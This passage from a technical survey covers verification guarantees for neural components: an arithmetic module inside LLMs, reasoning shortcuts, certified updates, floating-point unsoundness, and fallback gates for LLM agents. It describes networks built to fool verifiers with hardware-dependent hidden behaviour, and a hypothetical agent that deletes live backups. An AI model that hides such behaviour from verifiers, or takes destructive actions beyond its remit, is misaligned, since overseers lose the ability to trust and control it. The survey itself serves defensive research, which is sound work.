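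The module's arithmetic was exact in 18 of those 19 questions. The errors came afterwards, when Granite read the results back:

| What Granite did with a correct result | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read it as a decimal or a version number | 5 | 64 became 6.4 |
| Misjudged where the number began or ended | 9 | 84 became 840 |
| Doubted it | 4 | "5 * 250 = 1250? Wait, that's wrong" |

In the remaining question the module never triggered, because the sums contained dollar signs. Small rounding differences had changed Granite's text.

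Sah tested whether the inserted weights caused the failure by giving an unmodified Granite the same text and varying only how the last number, 1245, was split into tokens. Granite correctly divided it by 15 and got 83 when the tokens were 1 and 245, but tried to divide "1.2.4.5" when they were four single digits, so the encoding alone was enough to cause the failure.

Sah then changed the module to write groups of up to three digits. The score rose to 42 out of 60, with 18 of the 19 lost questions answered correctly again. On bare equations, however, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 97.1%, mostly because Granite is more likely to continue a number in a familiar format. The single-digit output had never harmed Qwen, which reads every digit as a separate token. The safety of the output format therefore depended on the host model, which a proof about the arithmetic could not have shown.

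An engineer can check for this fault without asking any maths questions, by comparing the tokens the module writes with those the host's tokenizer produces from the same text. This check would have caught the single digits immediately, but it may be too strict. Sah's records show that the tokenizer splits 99939 into 999 and 39, while the repaired module groups digits from the right, and Granite works well with both. The comparison shows exactly whether the encodings differ, but the engineer still has to test the host's later answers to find out whether the difference matters.

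### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network takes an input, such as a dashcam picture, and outputs concepts, such as whether there is a red light or a pedestrian. The rules then determine the answer from those concepts. In some designs, the rule layer controls the output so that the answer is always consistent with both the rules and the network's concepts. The rule layer's contract still assumes that those concepts are correct.

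Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so engineers usually train these networks only on the correct final answers. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain that this can lead to reasoning shortcuts, in which the system gives accurate answers that satisfy the rules even though its concepts are wrong.

In one driving example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Suppose the network reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light. The car still stops in the right situations, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. Neither the training error nor a test on new pictures will reveal the swap.

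Now someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians on the road:

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
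| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The vehicle waits at empty crossings and drives at pedestrians because its network's "pedestrian" output responds to red lights. An engineer could still prove that the vehicle always stops when the network reports a pedestrian. The proof would be correct, but it would not protect pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong concepts undermine tools for this kind of verification.

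The stopping-distance module also has a small shortcut, because it returns the same answer for speeds of 20 and −20. A range check helps here by rejecting negative speeds, but it can't detect the swapped concepts, because their values are all valid.

A shortcut can exist from the start of training and do no harm until the rules or the data change. Changes to the network can also cause drift. If two meanings fit the training data equally well, retraining from a different random starting point may replace the right one with the wrong one without changing the measured accuracy.

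### Counting the meanings that fit the rules

Engineers can determine mathematically, before training anything, whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) list every way of assigning concepts to the network's outputs and count those that satisfy all the rules. If only the intended assignment does, the rules allow no shortcuts.

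In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others also fit, including (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), because either pair of outputs can have the digits 0 and 3, and each pair can appear in either order. If a label fixes the second output as 1, the third must be 2 and only the first and last can swap, which leaves two assignments. Takemura and colleagues give four, which is the right count if outputs may share a digit.

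One test for shortcuts is to look for two concepts that can trade places without breaking a rule, as "pedestrian" and "red light" can. Takemura and colleagues prove that any set of rules with such a pair allows a shortcut, but that a set without one may allow shortcuts too. Suppose three outputs stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each output must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but rotating all three does not, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit.

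Their program uses a logic solver to search for every assignment that fits, and they prove that it misses none and reports no false ones. If it finds shortcuts, a second program adds constraints until none are left, which takes at most one round per shortcut. In favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of assignments that fit, but in the worst case someone has to label every ambiguous output.

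The approach was tested on eight benchmark problems, but it will not scale to every set of rules. With 20 concepts, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ one-to-one assignments. A solver can skip most of them, but deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so the hardest cases probably take exponential time.

The number of shortcuts an analysis finds also depends on which networks it allows. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) use a task in which a network learns handwritten digits from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1. The other two require only that if it reads a 2 as some digit a, it reads a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. With the digits 0 to 4 available, a can be 2, 3 or 4, so three readings fit and two of them are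 wrong. Both wrong readings give two different digits the same label. An analysis that requires a separate label for each digit therefore finds no shortcuts, but an actual network may not meet that requirement.

An exact result about the rules leaves another gap, because the analysis treats each output as standing for one definite thing. The list of assignments therefore has no entry for a network that reports a pedestrian for most pedestrians and for some postboxes.

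### Labelled examples and other remedies

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the training objective. A remedy can act on any of them. For example, training the driving network on the emergency rule as well as the ordinary one would penalize the swap, because the two concepts would no longer be interchangeable. This requires training data from emergencies, and it works only when some rule depends on the difference between the concepts.

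Labelling a few concepts directly can be very effective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives the network at least one labelled example of each concept where possible. The network turns every picture into a list of numbers and averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get that concept's prototype. It then classifies a new picture by its distance to each prototype, with the probability of concept k proportional to exp(−‖z − c_k‖²), where z is the new picture's list and c_k is the prototype of concept k. If there are two prototypes, at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer concept gets a probability of 88%.

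When a rule is broken, an ordinary network can repair the violation by changing any concept that would satisfy the rule. With prototypes, the correction also depends on which labelled examples the picture resembles. In an illustration with a picture of a dog, the training signals for dog, cat, duck and shark had sizes of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, whereas all four would have been about 1.0 in an ordinary network.

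Labelling one example per concept raised the concept F1 score from 4% with DeepProbLog, a standard neuro-symbolic system, to 96% on a handwritten-digit benchmark, and from 25% to 94% on a benchmark of logical patterns. F1 falls when the network misses a concept or reports one that is absent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving pictures. They criticize earlier remedies for requiring many labels or failing on harder benchmarks. To analyse how many shortcuts remain, they assume that pictures of each concept form a separate cluster, which is easier to arrange for digits than for street scenes.

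Takemura and Inoue's method needs no extra labels. It ties each network output to one statement in the logic, so that when a rule is broken, the correction goes directly to the output responsible. Many other methods let the network satisfy a rule with values between true and false. Their tests on handwritten digits include a case where the network has no labelled 6s and has to learn them from the rule "if the picture turned upside down is a 9, the picture is a 6". A network can satisfy this rule by never recognizing an upside-down 9, and so learn nothing about 6s. They report that their method significantly reduced both this kind of shortcut and the swapping kind. But Marconato and colleagues regard finding effective remedies that don't need much labelling as an open problem.

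A network can also learn to indicate when its output is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues review methods that combine several networks that have learned to interpret the same input differently. If half of them report a red light and the other half a pedestrian, the disagreement is at least a warning that the answers used in training do not determine which interpretation is correct.

### Checking the interface

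Range checks require the fewest resources of the protections described here, and they are the only one that can be complete, because a program can compare every input with the limits in the proof each time the module runs. The check has to run on the actual value while the system can still respond, and someone has to choose a response that works when every copy of the component fails at once.

Input monitors check a vaguer condition, that a new input resembles the data engineers used for training or testing. They raise an alarm if the input is too unusual. A monitor might detect a camera covered in mud or a type of road missing from that data. It would not detect the swapped concepts, because the pedestrian in front of the emergency vehicle may look like thousands of pedestrians in the training pictures. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. Sah's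 guard against dollar signs involved a similar trade-off, since it stopped the wrong triggers but also some useful ones.

Only labelled pictures test the meaning of an output directly. A formal test would need a definition, in terms of pixel values, of which pictures contain a pedestrian. Nobody has one, which is why engineers train a network for the task. The number of labels required depends on the fault. If the pedestrian and red-light outputs are completely swapped, the first picture with a pedestrian and no red light will reveal it, but pictures that contain both never will. Rarer confusions take many more labelled pictures to detect. If the network recognizes the pedestrian in all of 300 independent pictures, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in similar pictures. That is weak assurance for a braking system, even if the braking program has been proved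 correct.

These results apply to one combination of network, encoding, module and rules. Replacing Qwen with Granite made a harmless output format harmful, and a new traffic rule exposed a confusion that had never mattered. So engineers need to repeat the tests with the real parts connected whenever any part changes, and to include cases where the old and new rules give different answers.

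## Does a proof survive further training, compression and new hardware?

A component can lose its guarantee even when its inputs stay the same, because engineers train it on new data, store its weights in fewer bits to save memory, or move it to another chip. Guarantee erosion is the loss of a proved property because the deployed system no longer matches the one the proof describes. It can happen without a visible fault, since the new system may pass most of the tests the old one passed.

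### One changed weight

The hand-compiled adder computes the carry from the sum z of two digits as relu(2z − 18.5) − relu(2z − 19.5), which is 0 for whole-number sums up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. If further training lowered the first constant from 18.5 to 18, a change of less than 3%, sums up to 9 would still give 0, but every sum from 10 to 18 would give a carry of 1.5. The units digit of 7 + 5 would then be 12 − 10 × 1.5 = −3.

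The check of all 100 pairs of digits is still correct for the old constants, but the new constants define a different function that nobody has checked. Freezing the component avoids this problem, but often the network that needs the proof also needs updating.

A proof can cover a range of weights instead of a single set. Call the two constants a and b. For sums of 10 or more, the carry is b − a, as long as both constants are below 20. If each constant moves by at most 0.125, the carry for these sums stays between 0.75 and 1.25, and smaller sums still give exactly 0. If an error of up to 0.25 in the carry is acceptable, training can therefore change a to any value from 18.375 to 18.625 and b to any value from 19.375 to 19.625 without a new proof.

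These ranges also exclude some good updates. With a = 18 and b = 19, the carry is right for every pair of digits, but both constants are out of range. Because each constant's range is set separately, the ranges have to be narrow enough to keep the carry right even if the two constants move in opposite directions.

### A certified region for updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply this idea to trained networks. An engineer first sets a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on the task the network already does. The method then has four steps:

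1. A program gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. Together, the limits form a box around the current weights.
2. For each test example, the program calculates a lower bound on the score that any weights in the box could give the correct answer, and an upper bound on the score they could give each wrong answer. The example counts as correct only if the correct answer still wins.
3. An optimizer enlarges the box while trying to keep the accuracy calculated in this way above the requirement. A final check confirms that the finished box meets it.
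4. Engineers can then train the network on new data by any method. Whenever training moves a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit.

The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen maliciously, but it protects only the old task. A box containing only the current weights would satisfy the definition but make learning impossible. When a network learns several tasks in turn, the program keeps only the overlap of their boxes, so the range of allowed weights shrinks with each task.

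The requirement concerns average performance, which engineers estimate from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worst-case accuracy on N examples must exceed the requirement by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to give a confidence of 1 − β. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, that margin is 1.2 percentage points. The examples must not have been used to choose the box, because a box fitted to them would look safer than it is.

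A guarantee of average accuracy is much weaker than a proof for every input. If 2% of a braking network's images show pedestrians at night, the network could get all of them wrong and still be 98% accurate. The proof of a fallback controller has to show that the system it controls can never reach an unsafe state, so a guaranteed average can't replace any step in it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. It generally performed about as well as established methods for preventing networks from forgetting old tasks, none of which gave a useful guarantee in these tests. How much the network could still learn depended heavily on the shape of the box. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognize two handwritten digits had to learn two more. With an ordinary box, it reached 20% accuracy on the new pair. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered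 most for the old digits raised this to about 39%. When the program was also given some of the new data in advance, so that it could leave room for changes to the weights that would matter for the new digits, accuracy reached 73%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. The largest boxes were not the most useful, because the optimizer tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output.

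Depth is a more serious limitation because interval bounds get looser with every layer, so in a deep network the early layers can hardly change. The experiments on larger models updated only the final layers. The language-model tests trained a single layer that classified hate speech or sentiment from the fixed output of a larger model. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives useful guarantees when all the weights of a large language model change.

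The method adds a moderate amount of training time. Training a small network on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with it and 16 seconds without it. Demand for such guarantees already exists in medicine. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to a model if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

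When an update leaves the certified region, the network has to be verified again. Reusing parts of the old proof might reduce the work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied template-based reuse.

To prove that small changes to a picture can't change a network's answer, a verifier calculates the range of values each neuron could take, one layer at a time. A template is a set of ranges at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right answer. If the ranges in a new proof fit inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

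Das and colleagues reuse templates for many questions about one network, such as what happens when different groups of pixels change. They do not study retraining, but a template by definition depends only on the layers after it, so it would remain valid if an update changed only earlier layers. The verifier would then need to check only that the new ranges fit inside the template. An update that changes the final layers, as in the language-model tests of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, would invalidate the template.

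Even without retraining, the savings are limited. Suppose a network has L layers, the template comes after layer k, and a share ρ of the questions fit inside it. If making and searching the templates costs a fraction c of the full verification time, then verification speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

With 7 layers, a template after the second layer, c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the factor is about 1.5. If only a tenth of the questions fit, the factor falls to 0.97, and the templates take more time than they save.

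Whether one template can cover several questions depends on the neurons' ranges. When a ReLU neuron's range includes both positive and negative numbers, the verifier has to allow for both cases, and its bounds get looser. A template has to be at least as loose as every question it covers, so if the questions make different neurons uncertain, a template wide enough for all of them is usually too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues built FastCert, which tries a few questions first and skips templates where they won't help. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates.

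### An unchanged file that runs a different model

Companies often compress a language model for release by storing every weight as a 4-bit code, which stands for one of 16 levels on a scale shared by a group of weights. Test reports and approvals then refer to that exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach such a model new facts without changing the file.

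Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart and a weight's code stands for 0.3. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to that code, so training may move the weight anywhere in that interval, say to 0.34. A separate file records the 0.04 difference. Rounding the updated weights reproduces the released codes exactly, and removing the separate file restores the released model. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, this method stored 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. In a test on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion that the method constrained rounded back to their original codes.

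However, the running model uses 0.34 instead of 0.3, so it computes a different function. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the release's validation carries over to it. In one sequence of updates, the first update alone lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by 8.2 percentage points, even though every constrained weight still rounded to its released code. A model can also be useless even when its weights stay in their intervals. When Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had gone wrong and moved each weight back into its interval, the model's perplexity was about 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for the released model.

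The method does guarantee that the approved model can be recovered, which helps if an update turns out badly. Even this narrower guarantee depends on numerical precision. In exact arithmetic, the update formula keeps every weight inside its interval, but Liu and colleagues found that the numbers must also be stored precisely enough to resolve the distance to the interval's edge. In two runs that pushed the weights hard, a direct comparison of all the codes showed that one weight in 1.4 billion had left its interval at the sixth update.

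### Proof that an update was small

A company may let a customer fine-tune its model and then want evidence that the customer made only the agreed kind of change. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let the customer prove a fact about the new weights without revealing them. The proofs can show that the change stays within a limit on its overall size, its rank (the number of simple patterns that add up to the change), or the number of weights it alters.

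To check a limit on rank, the customer's software represents the change as a polynomial and commits to a breakdown into the permitted number of parts. The auditor tests the breakdown at a random point. For matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

The check on overall size is weaker than its theorem states. It adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times, and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. For a size limit of 1 and a 1% chance of error, the published formulas give 19 totals and a threshold of 4.06. According to the theorem, the size of an accepted update is almost certainly at most about 1.34. But an update that changes only one weight, by 4, has a size of 4 and passes every time, because every total is either 4 or −4.

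A correct proof that an update is small would still not show that the model is safe, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. The change that broke the adder altered a single weight by 0.5, so it would meet a strict limit of any of the three kinds. A limit on weight changes is useful for safety only with a second proof that every update within the limit preserves the required behaviour. The certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide such a proof, but only for average accuracy.

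### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Another option is to repeat part of the proof during operation. Some engineers use a neural network, called a neural certificate, as the barrier function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Despite its name, it is not a proof of safety until someone verifies that it meets the conditions for a barrier function. Further training of the certificate or the controller makes that verification out of date.

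Verifying the certificate for every state takes a lot of computation. A simple method that uses 100 grid points for each of six state variables has to check a trillion points, almost all of which the plant will never visit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states the plant could reach soon. A monitor calculates a region that is sure to contain them, and a verifier tests the certificate's conditions throughout that region. If the test fails, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe response.

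The warning must come early enough for the fail-safe response to work. If the monitor observes the plant every ε seconds and the response needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. For a car that needs 2 seconds to stop and a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds. Under these conditions, Henzinger and colleagues prove that the certificate holds for at least the next h seconds whenever the monitor reports no problem. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected faulty certificates with little extra computation.

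The monitor does not need access to the controller, so engineers can retrain the controller and keep the monitor, provided the predicted region still covers everything the new controller might do. But this method detects a bad certificate during flight rather than in the laboratory. As with any runtime check, a warning helps only if a proved fallback is available.

### The order of a sum

A proof can also fail when every weight stays the same. Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and all the results calculated from them as real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Consider the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴:

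- From left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0.
- If the computer first combines 2²⁴ with −2²⁴, it gets 0. Adding 1 gives 1.

Double precision, a 64-bit format, gives 1 in either order, but it has the same problem with 2⁵³. These errors can add up. In Sah's example, a computer starts from 2²⁴, adds 1 a hundred times and subtracts 2²⁴. The true answer is 100, but single precision gives 0 because each added 1 is lost to rounding.

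Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together (the batch size). Graphics processors split a sum into parts that run at the same time, so the order may also vary from one run to the next. Changing the order usually has a tiny effect on the result, but it can change the model's answer when two options were nearly tied. When Sah ran an unmodified Granite model on 60 word problems in padded batches of eight instead of one at a time, one of its wrong answers became right.

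### Verified networks that still fail

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such small errors to produce counterexamples. The verifier they tested, MIPVerify, is meant to determine whether any change to a picture, up to a certain size, could make a network classify it differently. They looked for pictures that barely passed this check, then searched the permitted changes for one where rounding error changed the classification.

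The search found counterexamples for classifiers of digits and small photographs, and for several PyTorch implementations of the same calculation on CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation makes different rounding errors, so each needed its own search. Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier has to account for rounding in both its own calculations and the deployed network's, and that ad hoc adjustments to tolerances won't solve the problem.

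Some later verifiers do handle their own rounding carefully. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this still leaves a gap, and distinguish two properties:

- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact, real-number output of the network.
- It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, on the actual chip and in any order of addition that might occur there.

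Even a careful verifier can prove a result that is wrong for a chip that adds numbers in a different order. For example, if 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is computed from left to right in single precision, every step is exact, so a verifier using that order proves that the result is exactly 2. But a chip that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately rounds each one away and returns 0. A verifier that followed the chip's order and rounded its bounds outwards would get a range from 0 to 4, which contains both answers.

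Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the order of addition is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or can vary, the bounds may miss some outputs. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the worst case, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist.

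To test real verifiers, researchers altered a digit classifier so that it would work normally under some kinds of arithmetic, with 98.11% accuracy, and misclassify almost everything under others, with 0.11% accuracy. On a graphics processor, one altered network was 0.11% accurate when it received one picture at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten. The table shows which verifiers detected that these networks were unsafe. The first type of network is triggered by precision and the others by the order of addition.

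| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Noticed | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Noticed | Noticed | Missed |

None of the eight verifiers is practically sound. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder order test to luck, such as a verifier happening to add the numbers in a different order than usual.

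The last column is less alarming than it looks, because the hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight combinations of software, chip and batch size tested, although some possible order of addition would make it do so. The precision failures are more worrying because both formats are in everyday use. These networks were built to deceive, whereas in an honestly trained network, rounding mostly matters for inputs near a decision boundary, as in Jia and Rinard's examples. The risk is larger for someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier, because a proof about the real-number version can't rule out hidden behaviour that depends on the hardware.

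### Making the arithmetic part of the proof

One solution is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual file formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, leave out details that affect rounding, so researchers instead write the network as a program, usually in C, and verify that. The proof then covers a particular order of operations, but it has to be redone for a new implementation. More recent research on proofs that allow for rounding includes *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

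Another solution is to avoid floating-point numbers. In fixed-point arithmetic, a computer stores each value as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as no partial sum goes out of range, and the error from rounding each product has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to make verification sound in practice, and Jia and Rinard had already suggested networks with quantized (coarsely rounded) values.

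Fixed-point arithmetic also has drawbacks. Converting a trained network rounds its weights, which produces a new network that needs its own proof. Fixed-point numbers also have a limited range, so a designer has to prove that every partial sum fits. An overflow during conversion to a 16-bit integer destroyed the first Ariane 5. Chawla and Dhiman similarly kept their story generator's totals within the range where its host's number format is exact.

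A proof with some margin can survive a change of number format. If a network's safety score is at least 0.3 for every permitted input, and the new arithmetic changes the score by at most 0.1, the score is still positive. The engineer only has to prove the limit on the change, without repeating the original proof.

### One module in several number formats

The arithmetic module that Sah built into two language models shows how quickly such a margin can run out. When the module multiplies, a carry is right as long as the total of the digit products is off by less than 0.5. Sah calculated the largest possible error for a total of 81, which is 9 × 9:

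| Arithmetic used for the module | Largest possible error at 81 | Is the carry guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.146 | Yes |
| 32-bit, with weights stored in 16 bits | 0.24 | Yes |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format for graphics processors | 0.30 | Yes |
| BF16, a 16-bit format, with sums in 32 bits | 1.43 | No |
| BF16 throughout | 6.64 to 14.70 | No |

The limits grow in proportion to the total, so with BF16 and 32-bit sums the guarantee holds only up to a total of 28.

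Without the guarantee, the module may still work, as it did in all of Sah's main BF16 tests in Qwen and nearly all of them in Granite. The worst case assumes that all the rounding errors are as large as possible and push in the same direction, which seldom happens. The errors Sah observed in BF16 were between 0.12 and 0.50, much smaller than the limit of 1.43 but sometimes just large enough to flip a carry. After a move from 32 bits to 16, the evidence that the module works therefore comes from tests instead of a proof, and the results differ between host models.

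Other operations are more sensitive to numerical precision. Sah also built a divider, which was right in all 10,000 test cases with 32-bit arithmetic, but in 73.9% with TF32 and 56.1% with BF16.

Compressing the module's weights to 8 or 4 bits breaks it. The error is 37.4 with 8 bits and 81.0 with 4, as large as the total. The failure comes from the neurons that let the module handle an unknown scale. Their scales grow by a factor of about 1.7 from one neuron to the next, so ten steps cover a factor of about 245. If the 8-bit codes are evenly spaced and cover the biggest weights, any weight less than about 1/250 of the biggest rounds to zero, and most of these neurons stop working. A trained network often tolerates this kind of rounding because many of its weights contribute a little to each result, whereas each of these neurons in the compiled module has a specific function.

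Sah's solution is to compress only the host and run the module separately in 32-bit arithmetic. The module in Qwen was still 100% accurate when the host's weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits. With an uncompressed host, however, running the module in 32 bits instead of 16 raises total memory use by about 13% for Granite and 24% for Qwen. The module's guarantee doesn't extend to the host. With 4-bit weights, Granite's score on a set of science questions fell from 75.5% to 65.0%, while the module's arithmetic stayed just as accurate.

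Compiler settings can also affect whether the guarantee holds. When there is no calculation to do, the module must add exactly zero to the host's results, which it does by feeding a very large negative number into a standard function. On some systems, an intermediate value then overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity gives exactly zero. A common compiler option called fast-math permits approximations that break this, so Sah lists it as unsupported. An engineer who turned it on to save time would leave the program and the weights unchanged, but the module might no longer add exactly zero. In another 16-bit format, FP16, the same large number can overflow and produce an invalid result, so Sah limits the number's size.

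Sah tested these combinations because the proof specifies the arithmetic it depends on. Many proofs about neural networks don't, so an engineer who moves a network to a new chip can't tell whether the proof still applies.

### What each change makes stale

The table assumes that the original proof was correct and that nothing else changes.

| Change | Evidence that becomes stale | Evidence that still holds |
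|---|---|---|
| Retraining a controller that has a verified fallback | Tests of the controller, and the measured rate of takeovers | The safety proof, if it treats the controller as a black box |
| Retraining the layers that feed a frozen module | Tests of what the module's inputs mean, and of the whole system | The theorem about the module, for inputs within its assumptions |
| Changing the verified component's own weights | The proof and all tests of the component | Only what someone has proved for a region that contains the new weights |
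| Updating a 4-bit model within its rounding intervals | All tests of the model's behaviour | The match with the released file, and the ability to restore it |
| Compressing the host but not the module | Tests of the host, and of the host and module together | The limit on the module's arithmetic error |
| Compressing the module, or changing its number format | The error limit, and any claim that the module is exact | The proof in real arithmetic, if the weights are the same |
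| Changing the chip, library, batch size or compiler options | Proofs that assume a particular precision or order of addition, and tests of borderline cases | Proofs that cover every order and format in use, and whole-number arithmetic that stays in range |

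## Does the fallback design carry over to language models and agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, for example to edit files, send email or change a cloud server's settings. The model is capable and nobody has proved much about it, so it could serve as the high-performance controller in a Simplex design. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls Simplex particularly relevant but warns that applying it to agents is not simple, because they fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

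The Simplex proof treats the main controller as a black box, so it holds regardless of why the controller chooses a bad action. The other parts of the design are harder to carry over to agents. A car's state, unsafe states and stopping distance follow from physics, but for an agent someone has to choose all of these.

### The analogy part by part

Take an agent that tidies a shared disk:

| Part of the design | Car approaching a wall | Agent tidying a disk |
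|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | Every file, copy and permission, and the programs that use them |
| Safety property | The car never touches the wall | No file that existed at the start becomes unrecoverable |
| Recoverable region | The gap is at least the stopping distance | Every such file has an intact copy that the agent cannot alter |
| Fallback action | Brake | Stop, keep all the copies and call a person |
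| Model of the surroundings | Equations of motion | What each file command does, and what else can change the disk |
| Switching logic | A check before each command to the motor | A gate on the only path to the disk |

The agent is the easier case in one respect, because a computer can read the contents of a disk exactly, while a car's sensors only estimate distances. But whether a deletion does harm depends mostly on facts that are not on the disk, such as whether a contract exists anywhere else or whether a colleague needs a spreadsheet tomorrow. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when they cannot establish such a fact. A gate could then treat every file whose status is unknown as one that somebody needs.

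The choice of safety property matters most. The natural requirement is that the agent deletes nothing anyone needs, but no program can check this. A program can check the property in the table without information about what anyone needs, though that property is stricter because it also protects things nobody needs.

### An agent that deletes the backups

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's disks below 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95%, with a folder on it called "active". The folder holds the live restore points, but the agent takes the name to mean backups still in preparation and deletes the contents. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so a program that checks only syntax and permissions would let it through.

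The simplest fallback is to refuse to act, which is safe only if the surroundings stay safe when the agent does nothing. Suppose the volume holds 1,000 gigabytes, is 95% full and gains 2 gigabytes of data an hour. After 25 hours it will be full and new backups will fail. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a safe halt in which the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and immediately alerts a human. On this disk, the halt works if someone responds within 25 hours. The calculation of the recoverable region should therefore include the response time, just as it includes the delay in a car's brakes. An agent that balances a power grid may have only seconds, so refusing to act is not a usable fallback there.

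A better gate replaces "delete" with "move to quarantine", where quarantine is a storage area the agent cannot change. Before the agent edits a file, the gate makes sure a copy exists. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents ARGUS, a framework with such a rule. ARGUS looks for an independent copy that matches the original byte for byte. It does not accept a call to a backup tool as evidence, because the tool might report success after writing an empty file. The rule still applies when a tool fails and the agent improvises another route, because it comes from the host's contracts and not from the agent's plan.

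Suppose the file agent's gate allows only four kinds of action: reading, creating new files, moving files to quarantine, and editing a file that has a verified copy. If every original file has an intact copy before one of these actions, it still has one afterwards. By induction, the agent never destroys the last intact copy of an original file, whatever the language model outputs. The proof assumes that the agent has no other path to the disk, that no other program removes the copies, and that the storage works.

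Quarantine takes up storage, which the proof doesn't account for. The agent's job was to free space, and moving a file to another folder on the same disk frees none, so the quarantine has to be on other storage, which also fills up. If the agent removes 10 gigabytes a day and the quarantine keeps everything for 30 days, it needs 300 gigabytes. When it is full, the gate has to block further deletions. After 30 days someone has to delete the files permanently, so the design guarantees only that people have 30 days to notice a mistake.

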